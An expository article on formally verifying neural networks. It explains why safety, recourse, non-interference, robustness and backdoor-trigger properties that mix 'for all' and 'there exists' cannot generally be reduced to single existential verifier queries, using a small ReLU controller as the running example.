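# Safety properties of neural networks that mix "for all" and "there exists", and why they do not reduce to existential queries

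## What a neural network verifier is asked, and what quantifiers say

Neural network verification means using a computer to prove that a trained network has a stated property on every input in a given range. Testing cannot do this, because the range usually holds infinitely many inputs and each test covers one. One much-studied network steers an aircraft clear of other aircraft. It takes in speeds, angles and a distance and scores each manoeuvre, and the aircraft makes the manoeuvre with the lowest score. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) describes a property that researchers have checked on this network, which is that the score for doing nothing stays below 1500 whenever the other aircraft is slow and at least 55,947 feet away and one's own aircraft is fast.

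The programs that check such properties, called verifiers, all check whether there is an input that meets given constraints. That is enough for the aircraft property, but much less clearly enough for a property like "in every state there is a safe action", which puts a "there is" inside an "every".

### ReLU networks and formulas about them

A feed-forward neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases, applies a fixed function to each entry of the result, and passes the new vector to the next layer. The fixed function is very often the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. In a ReLU network, each unit computes ReLU of a weighted sum. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) also lets some layers output the weighted sum itself,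 which is common in the last layer. Verification takes place after training, so the weights and biases are constants.

A network with two inputs, x and u, and two hidden units is enough to show most of what follows:

N(x, u) = ReLU(x + u) + ReLU(−x − u).

The two units receive the same number with opposite signs, so at most one of them is positive, and the output is |x + u|. For x = 2 and u = −1, the units give 1 and 0, and N is 1. For x = −2 and u = −1, they give 0 and 3, and N is 3. Here x can represent how far an object has drifted from its proper place, and u a correction that a controller adds, so the output is the remaining error. The drift x can be anywhere in [−2, 2], the controller chooses u from [−1, 1], and an error of at most 1 counts as safe.

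On either side of the line x + u = 0 the function N is linear. Every ReLU network is piecewise linear in this way, though a large one has vastly more pieces. This makes it possible to describe the network exactly in linear real arithmetic, the logic of linear equations and inequalities over the real numbers, joined by "and", "or" and "not" and by the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists". The equation y = ReLU(z) becomes

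(z ≤ 0 and y = 0) or (z > 0 and y = z),

and the whole network becomes one such clause per unit, plus the equations for the weighted sums. Albarghouthi points out that the size of this formula grows only in proportion to the size of the network. A property of the network is then a further formula about its inputs and outputs, such as "if −2 ≤ x ≤ 2 and −1 ≤ u ≤ 1, then N(x, u) ≤ 3". Smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid do not fit into linear arithmetic, and a verifier that works there has to approximate them.

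### The existential query

A verifier usually takes a triple. Cohen, Elboher and colleagues (2022), in *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification*, write it as ⟨N, P, Q⟩, where N is a network, P constrains its inputs and Q constrains its outputs. The existential query is whether some input satisfies P and produces an output that satisfies Q. The query is satisfiable if such an input exists and unsatisfiable otherwise.

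The paper's example is a network with one input v and two hidden units, which compute ReLU(10v) and ReLU(v). The output is three times the first plus four times the second, so for positive v it is 34v. If P is the condition that v lies between 20 and 21, and Q is the condition that the output exceeds 800, the query is unsatisfiable because the output is at most 34 × 21 = 714. If the threshold is 700 instead, the query is satisfiable, with v = 21 as a witness.

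When the verifier answers "satisfiable", it also returns the input it found, and anyone can check the answer by running the network on that input. An answer of "unsatisfiable" covers all of the infinitely many inputs that P allows, so no single run of the network can confirm it.

VNN-LIB is a common file format for these queries, and many verifiers read it in a yearly competition. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives the format its first formal definition, in which every constraint is a quantifier-free formula over the inputs and outputs of the networks involved. A user cannot write "for all" or "there exists" anywhere in the file. The only quantifier is an implicit "there exists" at the front of the query. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024) describes a query as the question of whether some assignment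 to the network inputs satisfies all the assertions at once.

A single query can already be hard. Each ReLU unit is in one of two cases, zero or positive. Once somebody has fixed the case for every unit, only linear inequalities remain, and linear programming solves those quickly. But a network with n units has up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases, and Bollig proves that the problem is NP-complete: a correct guess is quick to check, and no known method finds one quickly in every instance. Verifiers for ReLU networks can nonetheless answer exactly. As *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes, in practice they often relax the problem and enclose the output within bounds, which saves time at the price of some precision. In what follows a verifier is one that always answers, and answers correctly, over the real numbers. (Deployed networks compute with rounded floating-point numbers, and Roy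 and colleagues count that mismatch among the ways a verification result can go wrong.)

### Proving a "for all" by looking for a counterexample

Most properties that people want to verify begin with "for all", while the query begins with "there exists". The bridge between them is negation.

The standard case is local robustness, the requirement that small changes to one particular input leave the network's decision alone. Albarghouthi works it out for a network that sorts greyscale images into cats and dogs. Every pixel is a number between 0 and 1, and the network has two outputs, r₁ for "cat" and r₂ for "dog". Let c be a picture that the network correctly labels a cat. Robustness around c is the property that

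for every image x, if each pixel of x is within 0.1 of the same pixel of c, then r₁ > r₂.

A counterexample would be an image x that is within 0.1 of c at every pixel and for which r₁ ≤ r₂. Checking whether such an image exists is an existential query. Its input constraints are |xᵢ − cᵢ| ≤ 0.1 for each pixel i, each of which can be written as two linear inequalities, and its output constraint is r₁ ≤ r₂. If the verifier returns "satisfiable", it also returns an image that is a counterexample. If it returns "unsatisfiable", this proves that the property holds for every image in the range. With ten classes instead of two, there is one query for each of the nine rival classes, and the property holds if all nine are unsatisfiable.

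Logicians write ∀ for "for all", ∃ for "there exists" and ¬ for "not". For any condition φ on x, ∀x φ(x) means the same as ¬∃x ¬φ(x). In VNN-LIB, the person who writes the specification has to do this negation by hand, which *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) considers a defect.

The method works for any number of variables, as long as they all have the same quantifier. For example, the negation of the claim that N(x, u) ≤ 3 for every x in [−2, 2] and every u in [−1, 1] is a single query over the pair (x, u) with the output constraint N(x, u) > 3. This query is unsatisfiable because |x + u| is never more than 3 on these intervals, so the claim is true. If the bound is 1 instead, x = 2 and u = 1 satisfy the query, so the claim is false. The method also works for some properties that compare two runs of a network. Bollig's example is injectivity, which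 requires different inputs to always give different outputs. A counterexample is a pair of different inputs with equal outputs, and the verifier can search for one with a query over two copies of the network. N is not injective, since N(1, 0) and N(0, 1) are both 1.

### Why the order of the quantifiers matters

The controller in the small example does not have to cope with every correction. It has to have one good correction for each drift. The safety property is therefore

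∀x ∈ [−2, 2] ∃u ∈ [−1, 1]: N(x, u) ≤ 1.

A formula's quantifier prefix is the sequence of quantifiers at its start, here ∀∃. A variable may depend on the variables to its left, so u may be a different number for each x.

The property is true. The smallest error the controller can reach is |x| − 1 when |x| is more than 1, and 0 otherwise. This is largest at x = 2 and x = −2, where the corrections u = −1 and u = 1, respectively, bring the error down to exactly 1.

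Swap the quantifiers and the result is a different property:

∃u ∈ [−1, 1] ∀x ∈ [−2, 2]: N(x, u) ≤ 1.

The ∃∀ form requires the controller to choose one correction u before it knows the drift x, and it is false here. With u = 0, the error at x = 2 is 2. Any other u reduces the error at one end of the range and increases it at the other. For example, u = −1 gives an error of 1 at x = 2 but 3 at x = −2. The worst error for a fixed u is 2 + |u|, which is at least 2. The ∃∀ form always implies the ∀∃ form, since a correction that works for every x can be used for each x, but the converse does not hold.

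The same two kinds of claim can be made about image classifiers. Attackers have found universal adversarial perturbations, which are single small changes that fool a classifier on most of the images they are added to. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, contrasts these with the property that for every image there is some small change that fools the classifier, which reverses the order of the quantifiers. An attacker can prepare a universal perturbation once and reuse it, but may need a new change for each image if only the second property holds. A test in which every sampled image could be attacked is evidence for the second property, but does not show whether a single change would work across images.

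### Where negation stops helping

The ∀∃ property also depends on how far the object may drift. If x ranges over [−2.5, 2.5] and everything else stays the same, the property becomes false, because at x = 2.5 the best correction is still u = −1, which leaves an error of 1.5.

The two obvious verifier queries cannot determine whether the property holds. One is whether some pair (x, u) in the ranges has N(x, u) ≤ 1, and the other is whether some pair has N(x, u) > 1. The answer to both is yes, with (0, 0) and (2, 1) as examples. These answers are the same for the narrow and wide ranges of x, although the property is true on the narrow range and false on the wide one.

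Nor does negation turn the property into a query, as it did for robustness. The negation of "for every x there is a u with N(x, u) ≤ 1" is

∃x ∀u: N(x, u) > 1,

with x and u in their ranges as before. Both quantifiers have flipped, and there are still two different ones. A counterexample here is a drift x that no correction can repair. If somebody proposes x = 2.5, one query is enough to confirm it: fix x at 2.5 and look for a u in [−1, 1] with N(2.5, u) ≤ 1. The query is unsatisfiable, so 2.5 is indeed a counterexample. What is missing is a way to find the right x among infinitely many, or to show that there is none, when the test for each candidate is itself a query.

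An algorithm can still decide such properties. Bollig shows how to translate any formula about ReLU networks, whatever its quantifier prefix, into linear real arithmetic, a logic in which an algorithm can decide every statement. The difficulty lies in using only existential queries. Wurm proves that some properties with the prefix ∃∀ are complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. This hierarchy is a sequence of problem classes that starts with NP and its counterpart co-NP and adds a level for each further change of quantifier. Complexity theorists widely believe that the hierarchy does not collapse, meaning that its levels do not all coincide from some point on.

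The claim is therefore that properties of ReLU networks with a quantifier alternation are decidable, but that in general no procedure decides them with polynomially many existential queries unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. A quantifier alternation is a change in the prefix from ∀ to ∃ or back that no efficient rewriting removes. "Polynomially many" means that a fixed power of the size of the network and the property bounds the amount of work, queries included. Exponentially many queries may well be enough. "In general" means that no such procedure works for every network and every property of this form, so particular cases may still have shortcuts. The small example has one, though trained networks seldom do. Since |x + u| is a convex function, the property holds on the whole range of x if it holds at both ends, so two queries settle it, one at x = −2 and one at x = 2.

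## Where alternating properties come from

Properties like the one about drifts and corrections come up in control engineering, consumer credit, computer security and the study of why a network decided as it did. Wurm gives a common form for many of them:

Q₁ p ∈ P  Q₂ x ∈ A: Φ(N_p, x).

Here x is an input to the network, A is a region defined by linear inequalities, and p is a parameter that perturbs the situation. Q₁ and Q₂ are each either "for all" or "there exists". N_p is the network under the perturbation p, and Φ is a condition expressible as linear constraints on the network's values. The running example fits this form. Because N depends only on the sum x + u, the drift can be treated as p and the correction as the input, with ∀ for Q₁ and ∃ for Q₂. Wurm does not treat the order as fixed, and in some of his instances the input comes before the perturbation.

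The property depends on what p represents as well as on the quantifiers. An attacker may add p to the input or overwrite part of the input with it, as with a patch on an image. Then p behaves like one more input, and the property stays within linear real arithmetic. If p is a set of weights, each unknown weight multiplies an unknown value inside the network, and the formula is no longer linear. Finally, p can be trivial, leaving the network and its inputs unchanged.

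### A safe action in every state

A controller reads the state of a system, for instance its position and speed, and picks an action within the limits of the motors. To keep the system safe for good, it is enough to have a region C of safe states in which the controller never runs out of good moves:

∀x ∈ C ∃u ∈ U: f(x, u) ∈ C.

The first quantifier ranges over states, the second ranges over available actions, and f(x, u) is the next state. Engineers call such a region control invariant. The running example has this form if the drift at the next step is x + u. Every drift x in [−2, 2] has a correction u that brings it into [−1, 1], so the controller can keep the drift within [−2, 2] forever.

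In practice, engineers describe C with a function B. *Control Closure Certificates* (2025) requires B(x) ≤ 0 at every initial state and B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state. For every x, there must also be some u such that B(x) ≤ 0 implies B(f(x, u)) ≤ 0. For the drift, B(x) = |x| − 2 satisfies these conditions.

In continuous time the "there exists" is harder to spot. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, consider systems whose state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u. They use the opposite sign, so that C is the set where B(x) ≥ 0. C has to lie within the safe set, and every x in C has to satisfy

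∇B(x)·f(x) + sup over u ∈ U of ∇B(x)·g(x)u + α(B(x)) ≥ 0,

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The first two terms add up to the best rate of change of B that the controller can achieve at x. Well inside C, the condition lets B fall. At the edge, where B is 0, there has to be an action that stops it from falling. The supremum stands in for "there exists": since U is a closed box, some u attains it, and the inequality holds exactly when some action satisfies it. A function B of this kind is a control barrier function, a notion that Vertovec and colleagues take from Ames and colleagues' *Control Barrier Functions* (2019). In this version u enters linearly, which makes the supremum easy to compute. When a network takes u as an input, as N does, there is usually no such shortcut.

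Engineers who build robot arms, walking robots, cruise control and satellites want this checked. Neural networks can appear in either B or f. B can be a trained network, since a good B is hard to construct by hand, but someone must then prove that it meets the condition at every state. Vertovec and colleagues identify this proof as the main computational bottleneck. A network can also be part of f. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (Ye, Zhang and Xu, 2026) studies systems whose model is a known physical part plus a network that corrects it, and approximates the largest control invariant set from inside and from outside.

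Much of the difficulty comes from the limits on the control u, since a controller with unlimited strength could cancel any drift. *Formal Verification of Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions for Safe Stabilization with Bounded Controls* (2025) verifies two nonlinear examples, one with one control in [−1, 1] and the other with two controls in [−2, 2]. The limits required extra variables, and verification took longer than in earlier work.

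Wind or sensor noise adds another quantifier, because the action has to work whatever disturbance w follows:

∀x ∈ C ∃u ∈ U ∀w ∈ W: f(x, u, w) ∈ C.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a leading verifier, gives conditions under which a system stays inside a region for every disturbance up to a bound. In the running example, suppose a push w between −0.5 and 0.5 arrives after the correction, so the error is |x + u + w|. At x = 2 the best correction leaves an error of 1, and a push of 0.5 makes it 1.5, so the controller can no longer guarantee an error of at most 1. Because the controller must choose u before it knows w, the prefix is ∀x ∃u ∀w, which has two alternations. If it could measure the push first, the prefix would be ∀x ∀w ∃u, which has only one.

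### Recourse for every applicant

When a lender's model turns somebody down, that person may or may not be able to do something about it. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define recourse as the ability to change a model's decision by altering features that are in one's power to alter. Let x be an applicant's features, f(x) = +1 an approval and f(x) = −1 a rejection, and let A(x) contain the changes open to that applicant. A(x) leaves out changes to age that nobody can make, allows people to gain a doctorate but not to lose one, and keeps the number of credit cards whole. A model gives recourse to everybody in a population R if

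∀x ∈ R with f(x) = −1 ∃a ∈ A(x): f(x + a) = +1.

For a single applicant, only the "there exists" remains. Ustun and colleagues use an integer programming solver to check whether some change would get the applicant approved. In their experiments, the solver took under a tenth of a second to find the easiest change or prove that none exists. For a population, they run it on every rejected person in a sample. Even the most accurate classifier possible for its data can fail the property. In one of their examples, such a classifier approves only people who have all d yes-or-no features, so anyone who lacks a feature that cannot change will always be rejected.

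A sample gives little information about applicants outside it. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (Lawless, Weng and colleagues, 2025) therefore checks recourse over a whole region of possible people. A region is responsive if everyone in it has recourse and confined if no one does. The two properties have different quantifier prefixes. "Confined" means ∀x ∀a: f(x + a) ≠ +1, and one search for a pair (x, a) that leads to approval decides it. "Responsive" is the alternating property above. To test it, the method searches for the largest confined box of feature values, and the region is responsive if there is no such box, not even a single point. This search has the form ∃ box ∀x ∀a. The method runs within seconds on real datasets, but it works only for linear classifiers, which are far simpler than ReLU networks.

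The answer is useful in lending, medicine, sentencing and content moderation. US law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the principal reason for the decision, but Ustun and colleagues point out that this reason may not help them get approved next time. Lawless and colleagues cite a model for allocating donor livers in the United Kingdom that excluded all young patients, however ill they were. They also audit a Pennsylvania sentencing risk score that has no public dataset, which is possible because their method needs only the model and a description of the region. In content moderation, by contrast, the confined case is desirable, because a platform wants malicious users to be unable to avoid detection by changing their features.

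*Responsiveness Verification* (2025) goes beyond linear models by sampling the points that a person can reach, which requires only black-box access to the model. With either method, the answer depends on what A(x) contains. If A(x) permits an income to rise from $50,000 to $1 million, the applicant counts as having recourse even though such a raise is unrealistic.

### Runs that must have a match

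Some requirements compare several runs of one system. Clarkson and Schneider named them hyperproperties in 2008, and *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) introduced HyperLTL, a logic that quantifies over whole runs. *On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2025) begins with a requirement for programs with secret inputs and public outputs: any two runs with the same public inputs must have the same outputs. This is a ∀∀ property, and a search over two copies of the program can find a violation.

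If the program makes random choices, however, two runs may differ even though the secret played no part. Security researchers then use generalized non-interference:

∀π₁ ∀π₂ ∃π₃: π₃ has the secret inputs of π₁ and the outputs of π₂.

All three variables range over runs of the program. *A Temporal Logic for Strategic Hyperproperties* (2021) explains that, for programs without public inputs, if the property holds, any output an observer sees is compatible with every possible sequence of secrets. *MGHyper* (2019) lists other security policies that need the ∀∃ pattern, including restrictiveness and separability. To show that a program violates such a policy, one must find a run and prove that no other run matches it. *Finding ∀∃ Hyperbugs using Symbolic Execution* (2025) notes that the usual bug-finding methods cannot prove this because they explore only some of the runs, and a match may exist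 among the rest.

Properties about knowledge reverse the order of the quantifiers. An adversary knows a fact on a given run if the fact holds on every run that looks the same to the adversary, so "on some run the adversary knows the secret" is an ∃∀ property. Beutner and Finkbeiner also express "on some run, one agent knows that another does not know" as a formula with the prefix ∃∀∃∃.

A feed-forward network has no random choices, and one run is just one input with its output. Wurm carries non-interference over by dividing the input coordinates into public and secret ones:

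∀x ∀x′: if x and x′ agree on the public coordinates, then N(x) = N(x′).

This has no alternation, and a tool that compares two networks can decide it. The trouble is that hardly any trained network satisfies it. If the secret correlated with anything in the training data, the outputs will differ, typically by a margin far too small to matter. Wurm's tolerant version compares two populations A₁ and A₂, such as records that were in the training data and records that were not. It allows a tolerance δ:

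∀x ∈ A₁ ∃x′ ∈ A₂: the distance between N(x) and N(x′) is at most δ,

and the same with A₁ and A₂ exchanged. Mathematicians would say that the Hausdorff distance between the two sets of outputs is at most δ. An auditor could use it to check whether a model's outputs give away a protected attribute or membership in the training set. Wurm concludes that the property that is easy to check and the one people want are exactly one quantifier alternation apart.

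That is true of this version, but the tolerance is not what causes the alternation. One could also require that N(x) and N(x′) differ by at most δ whenever x and x′ agree on the public coordinates, and the prefix would still be ∀∀. Wurm himself treats a close relative of this, the fairness condition that similar people get similar outcomes, as a kind of robustness. The alternation appears because the population version lets an output of one group find its match anywhere in the other group. (Surjectivity, which Bollig writes as "for every output y there is an input x with N(x) = y", has the same pattern.)

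The running example shows how much the two versions can differ. Suppose that u is the secret and x is public, with u = −1 throughout A₁, u = 1 throughout A₂ and x anywhere in [−2, 2]. The outputs are |x − 1| in one population and |x + 1| in the other, and both take every value from 0 to 3, so the populations are indistinguishable even with δ = 0. But at x = 2 the outputs are 1 and 3, so an observer who knows that x = 2 can work out the secret from the output. The population version protects only against an observer who sees nothing but the output. Even that observer might be able to make a good guess from how often different outputs occur, because the population version only compares which outputs are possible.

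### Perturbations and backdoors

A classifier is robust nowhere if every input has some small change that alters its class. Write class(x) for the class that the network assigns to x. The claim is then

∀x ∈ A ∃τ with ‖τ‖ ≤ ε: class(x + τ) ≠ class(x),

where x ranges over all inputs in the region of use and τ over small changes. Wurm suggests that it matters for a safety case, the documented argument that a system is fit for use, when the argument is that a fallback mechanism is always needed. A single robust input refutes the claim, so its negation is ∃x ∀τ.

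A universal perturbation needs the quantifiers the other way round:

∃τ with ‖τ‖ ≤ ε ∀x ∈ A: class(x + τ) ≠ class(x).

In the running example with the correction fixed at u = 0, a classifier can label a drift x "safe" if N(x, 0) ≤ 1 and "unsafe" otherwise. With ε = 1.5, every drift in [−2, 2] can change class, so the classifier is robust nowhere in that range. For example, 0 becomes unsafe when it moves to 1.5, and 2 becomes safe when it moves to 1. Yet no universal perturbation of any size exists, because no single shift makes both −2 and 2 safe. The ∃∀ formula allows no exceptions, so it is stricter than what attackers have achieved against image classifiers.

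A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that somebody plants in a network, usually through its training data. The network works normally until an input carries a trigger, such as a small patch of particular pixels in one corner, and then it outputs the attacker's chosen class j whatever the rest of the image shows. Anybody who uses a network that others have trained has reason to check for one. Wurm's formula is

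∃τ ∈ Gᴵ ∀x ∈ A: class(x with τ written over the pixels in I) = j.

I is the set of pixels that the patch covers, and G is a finite list of values that each of these pixels can take. The "there exists" ranges over a finite, though possibly enormous, number of patches, while the "for all" ranges over a continuum of images. Tools that search for triggers by gradient methods let pixel values vary continuously. Wurm shows that the restriction to G matters by constructing a network on which the only trigger these tools could find uses a value between those in G, so no real patch can have it.

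The answer to this question doesn't show whether somebody tampered with the network. If I covers most of the image, a clean network will probably have a "trigger" too, since a nearly complete picture of a cat makes the network classify the image as "cat". And if a planted trigger works on 99 images out of 100, the formula is false. A procedure by Pham and Sun, which Wurm discusses, instead checks whether any trigger of a given shape reaches a given success rate.

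### Small sets of features that settle a decision

One way to explain a neural network's decision is to point to a few features that were enough for it. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) distinguishes three meanings of "enough". The decision must stay the same either when the other features are set to a fixed baseline, such as a mask symbol in a text, or with high probability when they are drawn at random, or for all their values within a distance ε of the original. Only the last meaning, which the paper calls a robust sufficient reason, contains a "for all".

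The set of all features is always sufficient, and it explains nothing. A useful explanation has to be small, which adds the "there exists":

∃S with at most k features ∀z with ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε: class(x on S, z elsewhere) = class(x).

Here the input x is fixed, S ranges over sets of features, and z supplies values for the features outside S. Checking a given S is an ordinary verification question, which *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) writes as the requirement that the label stay the same on every completion of S.

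In the running example, with the classes "safe" and "unsafe", suppose one feature is fixed and the other varies over its whole range. At the input (0, 0), the drift alone is a sufficient reason, since |0 + u| is at most 1 for every correction u, but the correction alone is not, because u = 0 with x = 2 is unsafe. The input (2, −1) is also safe, but its explanation needs both features, because keeping only x = 2 allows u = 1 and keeping only u = −1 allows x = −2, both with an error of 3.

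Bassan and colleagues say the strict meaning particularly suits safety-critical systems, where a single exception may be crucial. They trained image and language classifiers to output a small set of features along with each prediction. For the strict version, they used an adversarial attack on the remaining features during training, which encourages sufficiency but does not prove it. Proving it requires a verifier, and practical verifiers sometimes stop without an answer. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) allows for this by sorting features into those the verifier proved irrelevant, those for which it found an input that changes the decision, and those it left undecided.

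### Certificates whose parameters must exist

The barrier condition for control took the function B as given, but whoever designs the controller has to find B first. If B is a network with weights θ, the whole task is to establish

∃θ ∀x ∃u: B_θ satisfies the barrier condition at state x with action u.

If the controller is fixed, u drops out and ∃θ ∀x remains. The classic certificate for that case is a Lyapunov function, an energy-like function that is lowest at a resting point and falls along every path of the system, which proves that the system settles at that point. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) trains such functions as ReLU networks and certifies them, including for systems whose controller is a neural network. It proves that checking even one given function is co-NP-complete, like checking robustness, and finding θ requires a search in addition to that check.

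Finding a certificate proves that a system meets its requirement. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) uses certificates in this way for a wide range of requirements on how a system behaves over time. A failed search does not prove that the system is unsafe, because a safe system may have no certificate among networks of the chosen size.

In two of Wurm's other problems, "there exists" also ranges over weights. The first is repair. A network that fails certification may need a repair, and the engineers want to change as little as possible so that the rest of the safety case remains valid. They therefore ask whether some change to at most k weights makes the output acceptable for every input in A. The second is watermark removal. A model's owner can train it to give prescribed answers to a few secret key inputs, in order to recognise stolen copies. A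 thief wants a network of limited size that agrees with the original on every ordinary input but gives a wrong answer to at least one key. Whether such a network exists is again an ∃∀ property. With a tool that compares two networks, the owner can show that a particular attempt to remove the watermark has failed, but not that every attempt will.

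## Alternations that are only apparent

A formula about a network can contain both quantifiers and still reduce to one or two existential queries. Specification writers often use "there exists" only to name an output or a distance, which makes the formula look like "in every state there is a safe action" though it is much simpler. Five tests cover the usual cases, and each is a way to rewrite the formula without changing its meaning.

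### Variables that a function fixes

A specification usually gives the output of a network a name, y, and adds the condition N(x) = y. The new variable needs a quantifier, and either one will do:

∃y (N(x) = y and φ(x, y)) is equivalent to ∀y (if N(x) = y, then φ(x, y)).

Exactly one y equals N(x), so both formulas are true just when φ holds for x and N(x). The same goes for values inside the network. Bollig's translation into linear real arithmetic puts a "there exists" in front of the weighted sum of every ReLU unit and in front of every hidden layer. In that style, the claim that N(x, u) ≤ 3 on the usual ranges becomes

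∀x ∀u ∃h₁ ∃h₂ (h₁ = ReLU(x + u) and h₂ = ReLU(−x − u) and h₁ + h₂ ≤ 3).

This formula has the prefix ∀∃, but x and u determine h₁ and h₂, so we can quantify h₁ and h₂ with "for all" instead, which removes the alternation.

A block is a run of quantifiers of the same kind. Wurm proves that the variables for a network's internal values and outputs can always join the block of the inputs they depend on, so they never add a block of their own. For example, writing out the hidden values in the negated safety property ∃x ∀u: N(x, u) > 1 still leaves two blocks, because these values depend on u and can join the "for all". A property with two blocks therefore lies no higher than the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, and it may be easier than that.

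Permutation invariance is a less obvious case. Bollig imagines a network that predicts a candidate's votes from the ages of m people, where the order of the ages should not matter. His formula is

∀x ∃y: N(π(x)) = y for every reordering π.

The requirement that a network N give the same output however its inputs are reordered can be written as ∀x ∃y ∀π: N(π(x)) = y, where π ranges over the reorderings. One of the reorderings leaves x unchanged, so y must be N(x). The property is therefore equivalent to ∀x ∀π: N(π(x)) = N(x), which has no existential quantifier.

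The test requires exactly one value, so a tie for the highest score fails it. If "cat" ties with another class, "some top class is 'cat'" is true but "every top class is 'cat'" is false. Wurm avoids this by breaking ties in favour of the class with the lowest number. The correction u in the running example also fails the test, because x does not determine it. At x = 1, corrections from −1 to 0 keep the error within 1 and positive ones do not, so "some u" and "every u" give different answers.

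### Finite ranges

A quantifier over a finite list is an abbreviation:

∃i ∈ {1, …, k} φᵢ is equivalent to φ₁ or φ₂ or … or φₖ,

and "for all" expands into "and" in the same way. Suppose that the controller in the running example has only three settings, −1, 0 and 1. The safety property is then

∀x ∈ [−2, 2]: N(x, −1) ≤ 1 or N(x, 0) ≤ 1 or N(x, 1) ≤ 1.

A counterexample is a drift x at which all three errors exceed 1, and we can search for one with a single existential query over three copies of the network. The query is unsatisfiable, since the correction −1 works for every x from 0 to 2 and 1 works for the rest. If x ranges over [−2.5, 2.5], the query is satisfiable with x = 2.5, where the errors are 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. If the property holds with the three settings, it also holds when the controller may choose any u in [−1, 1], but failure with a finite set of settings does not generally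 show that the property fails for the whole interval. With only the settings −0.5 and 0.5, for example, the controller fails at x = 2, although the correction −1 would have worked.

A dataset is also a finite range. Checking whether a single perturbation fools a classifier on all of 1,000 given images takes one query with 1,000 copies of the network, all sharing the perturbation. Checking whether each image has its own perturbation that fools the classifier takes 1,000 queries with one copy each. Neither answer extends to images outside the dataset.

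The expansion has to stay small, which sometimes takes some thought. Ten people have 3,628,800 possible orders, but permutation invariance needs only nine comparisons, one for each pair of neighbours in the list. Every reordering is a sequence of swaps between neighbours, so if these swaps never change the output, no reordering does. Bollig's formula for "these two outputs have the same top classes" lists a case for every set of classes, which makes 1,024 cases for ten classes. If ties are broken by class number, each output has a single top class and only ten cases are needed.

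This simplification does not work for backdoor triggers in general, because the number of possible triggers grows exponentially with the number of pixels. A patch of 25 black or white pixels can take 2²⁵ = 33,554,432 forms, and with 256 shades of grey the number is 2²⁰⁰. Wurm proves that trigger detection is complete for the second level even when each pixel has just two possible values. A quantifier over a finite range can be removed efficiently by listing its values only if the number of values is polynomial in the size of the problem.

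### Premises and negations

"If A, then B" means "not A, or B", so a quantifier inside A stands under a hidden "not" and flips when it moves to the front:

if (∃z φ(z)), then ψ is equivalent to ∀z (if φ(z), then ψ),

provided that z does not occur in ψ. Bollig uses a premise of this kind in his formula for robustness. He measures the difference between two images x and x′ by adding up |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| over all pixels. Absolute values are not linear, so he introduces auxiliary distances: "if there are z₁, …, zₘ such that each zᵢ equals |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| and their sum is at most ε, then x and x′ have the same class". The "there exists" counts as a "for all", and the whole property is universal. (The images also determine the distances, so the test for functions would have given the same result.)

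In the running example, the place of the "if" makes all the difference. Compare two claims about a drift x:

∀x: if ∃u ∈ [−1, 1] with N(x, u) ≤ 1, then |x| ≤ 2;

∀x: if |x| ≤ 2, then ∃u ∈ [−1, 1] with N(x, u) ≤ 1.

Together, the two formulas mean that the controller can repair exactly the drifts in [−2, 2]. In the upper formula, "there exists" is in the premise, so a single query can decide it by searching for x and u with |u| ≤ 1, N(x, u) ≤ 1 and |x| > 2. No such pair exists, so the formula holds. The lower formula is the original safety property, and its "there exists" remains. A specification that joins the two with "if and only if" therefore still includes the lower formula, which is the harder one to check.

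Premises can also hide an alternation. "Whenever every correction is safe, the drift is zero" has no "there exists" in it:

∀x: if (∀u ∈ [−1, 1]: N(x, u) ≤ 1), then x = 0.

The inner quantifier becomes ∃u when it is moved to the front, so the prefix is ∀∃. The same happens with "wherever the classifier is robust, its answer is correct". To count alternations correctly, one has to treat each premise as negated, move every "not" inwards as far as it will go, and then read off the quantifiers.

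### Unrelated variables

Two claims about different variables remain two claims, even if a program has merged their prefixes:

(∀x φ(x)) and (∃y ψ(y)) is equivalent to ∀x ∃y (φ(x) and ψ(y)).

As long as neither range is empty, the prefix can also be written ∃y ∀x. For example, "3 is the largest error in the running example" means that no pair (x, u) gives an error above 3 and some pair gives exactly 3. Two queries together settle this claim. The query for a pair with error above 3 should be unsatisfiable, and the query for a pair with error exactly 3 should be satisfiable, as it is at (2, 1).

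The order of the quantifiers can matter even when each inequality contains only one of the variables. Let x and y range over [−1, 1] and consider the condition "x > 0 if and only if y > 0". Every x has a y that satisfies the condition, but no single y works for every x. For such a formula, one could solve the cases for y separately and combine the results, but the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of inequalities.

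### Two runs under one quantifier

Some properties compare two runs of a network and so mention two inputs. What counts is whether the inputs have the same quantifier. Monotonicity in input i, for instance, is

∀x ∀x′: if x′ᵢ ≥ xᵢ and x and x′ agree elsewhere, then N(x′) ≥ N(x).

Wurm notes that regulation requires monotonicity in credit scoring and insurance pricing, where a risk score must not fall when a risk factor rises. We can search for a violation with one query over two copies of the network, as with injectivity. The running example is not monotone in x on [−2, 2], because the error with u = 0 falls from 2 to 0 as x rises from −2 to 0. It is monotone on [1, 2], because x + u is never negative there.

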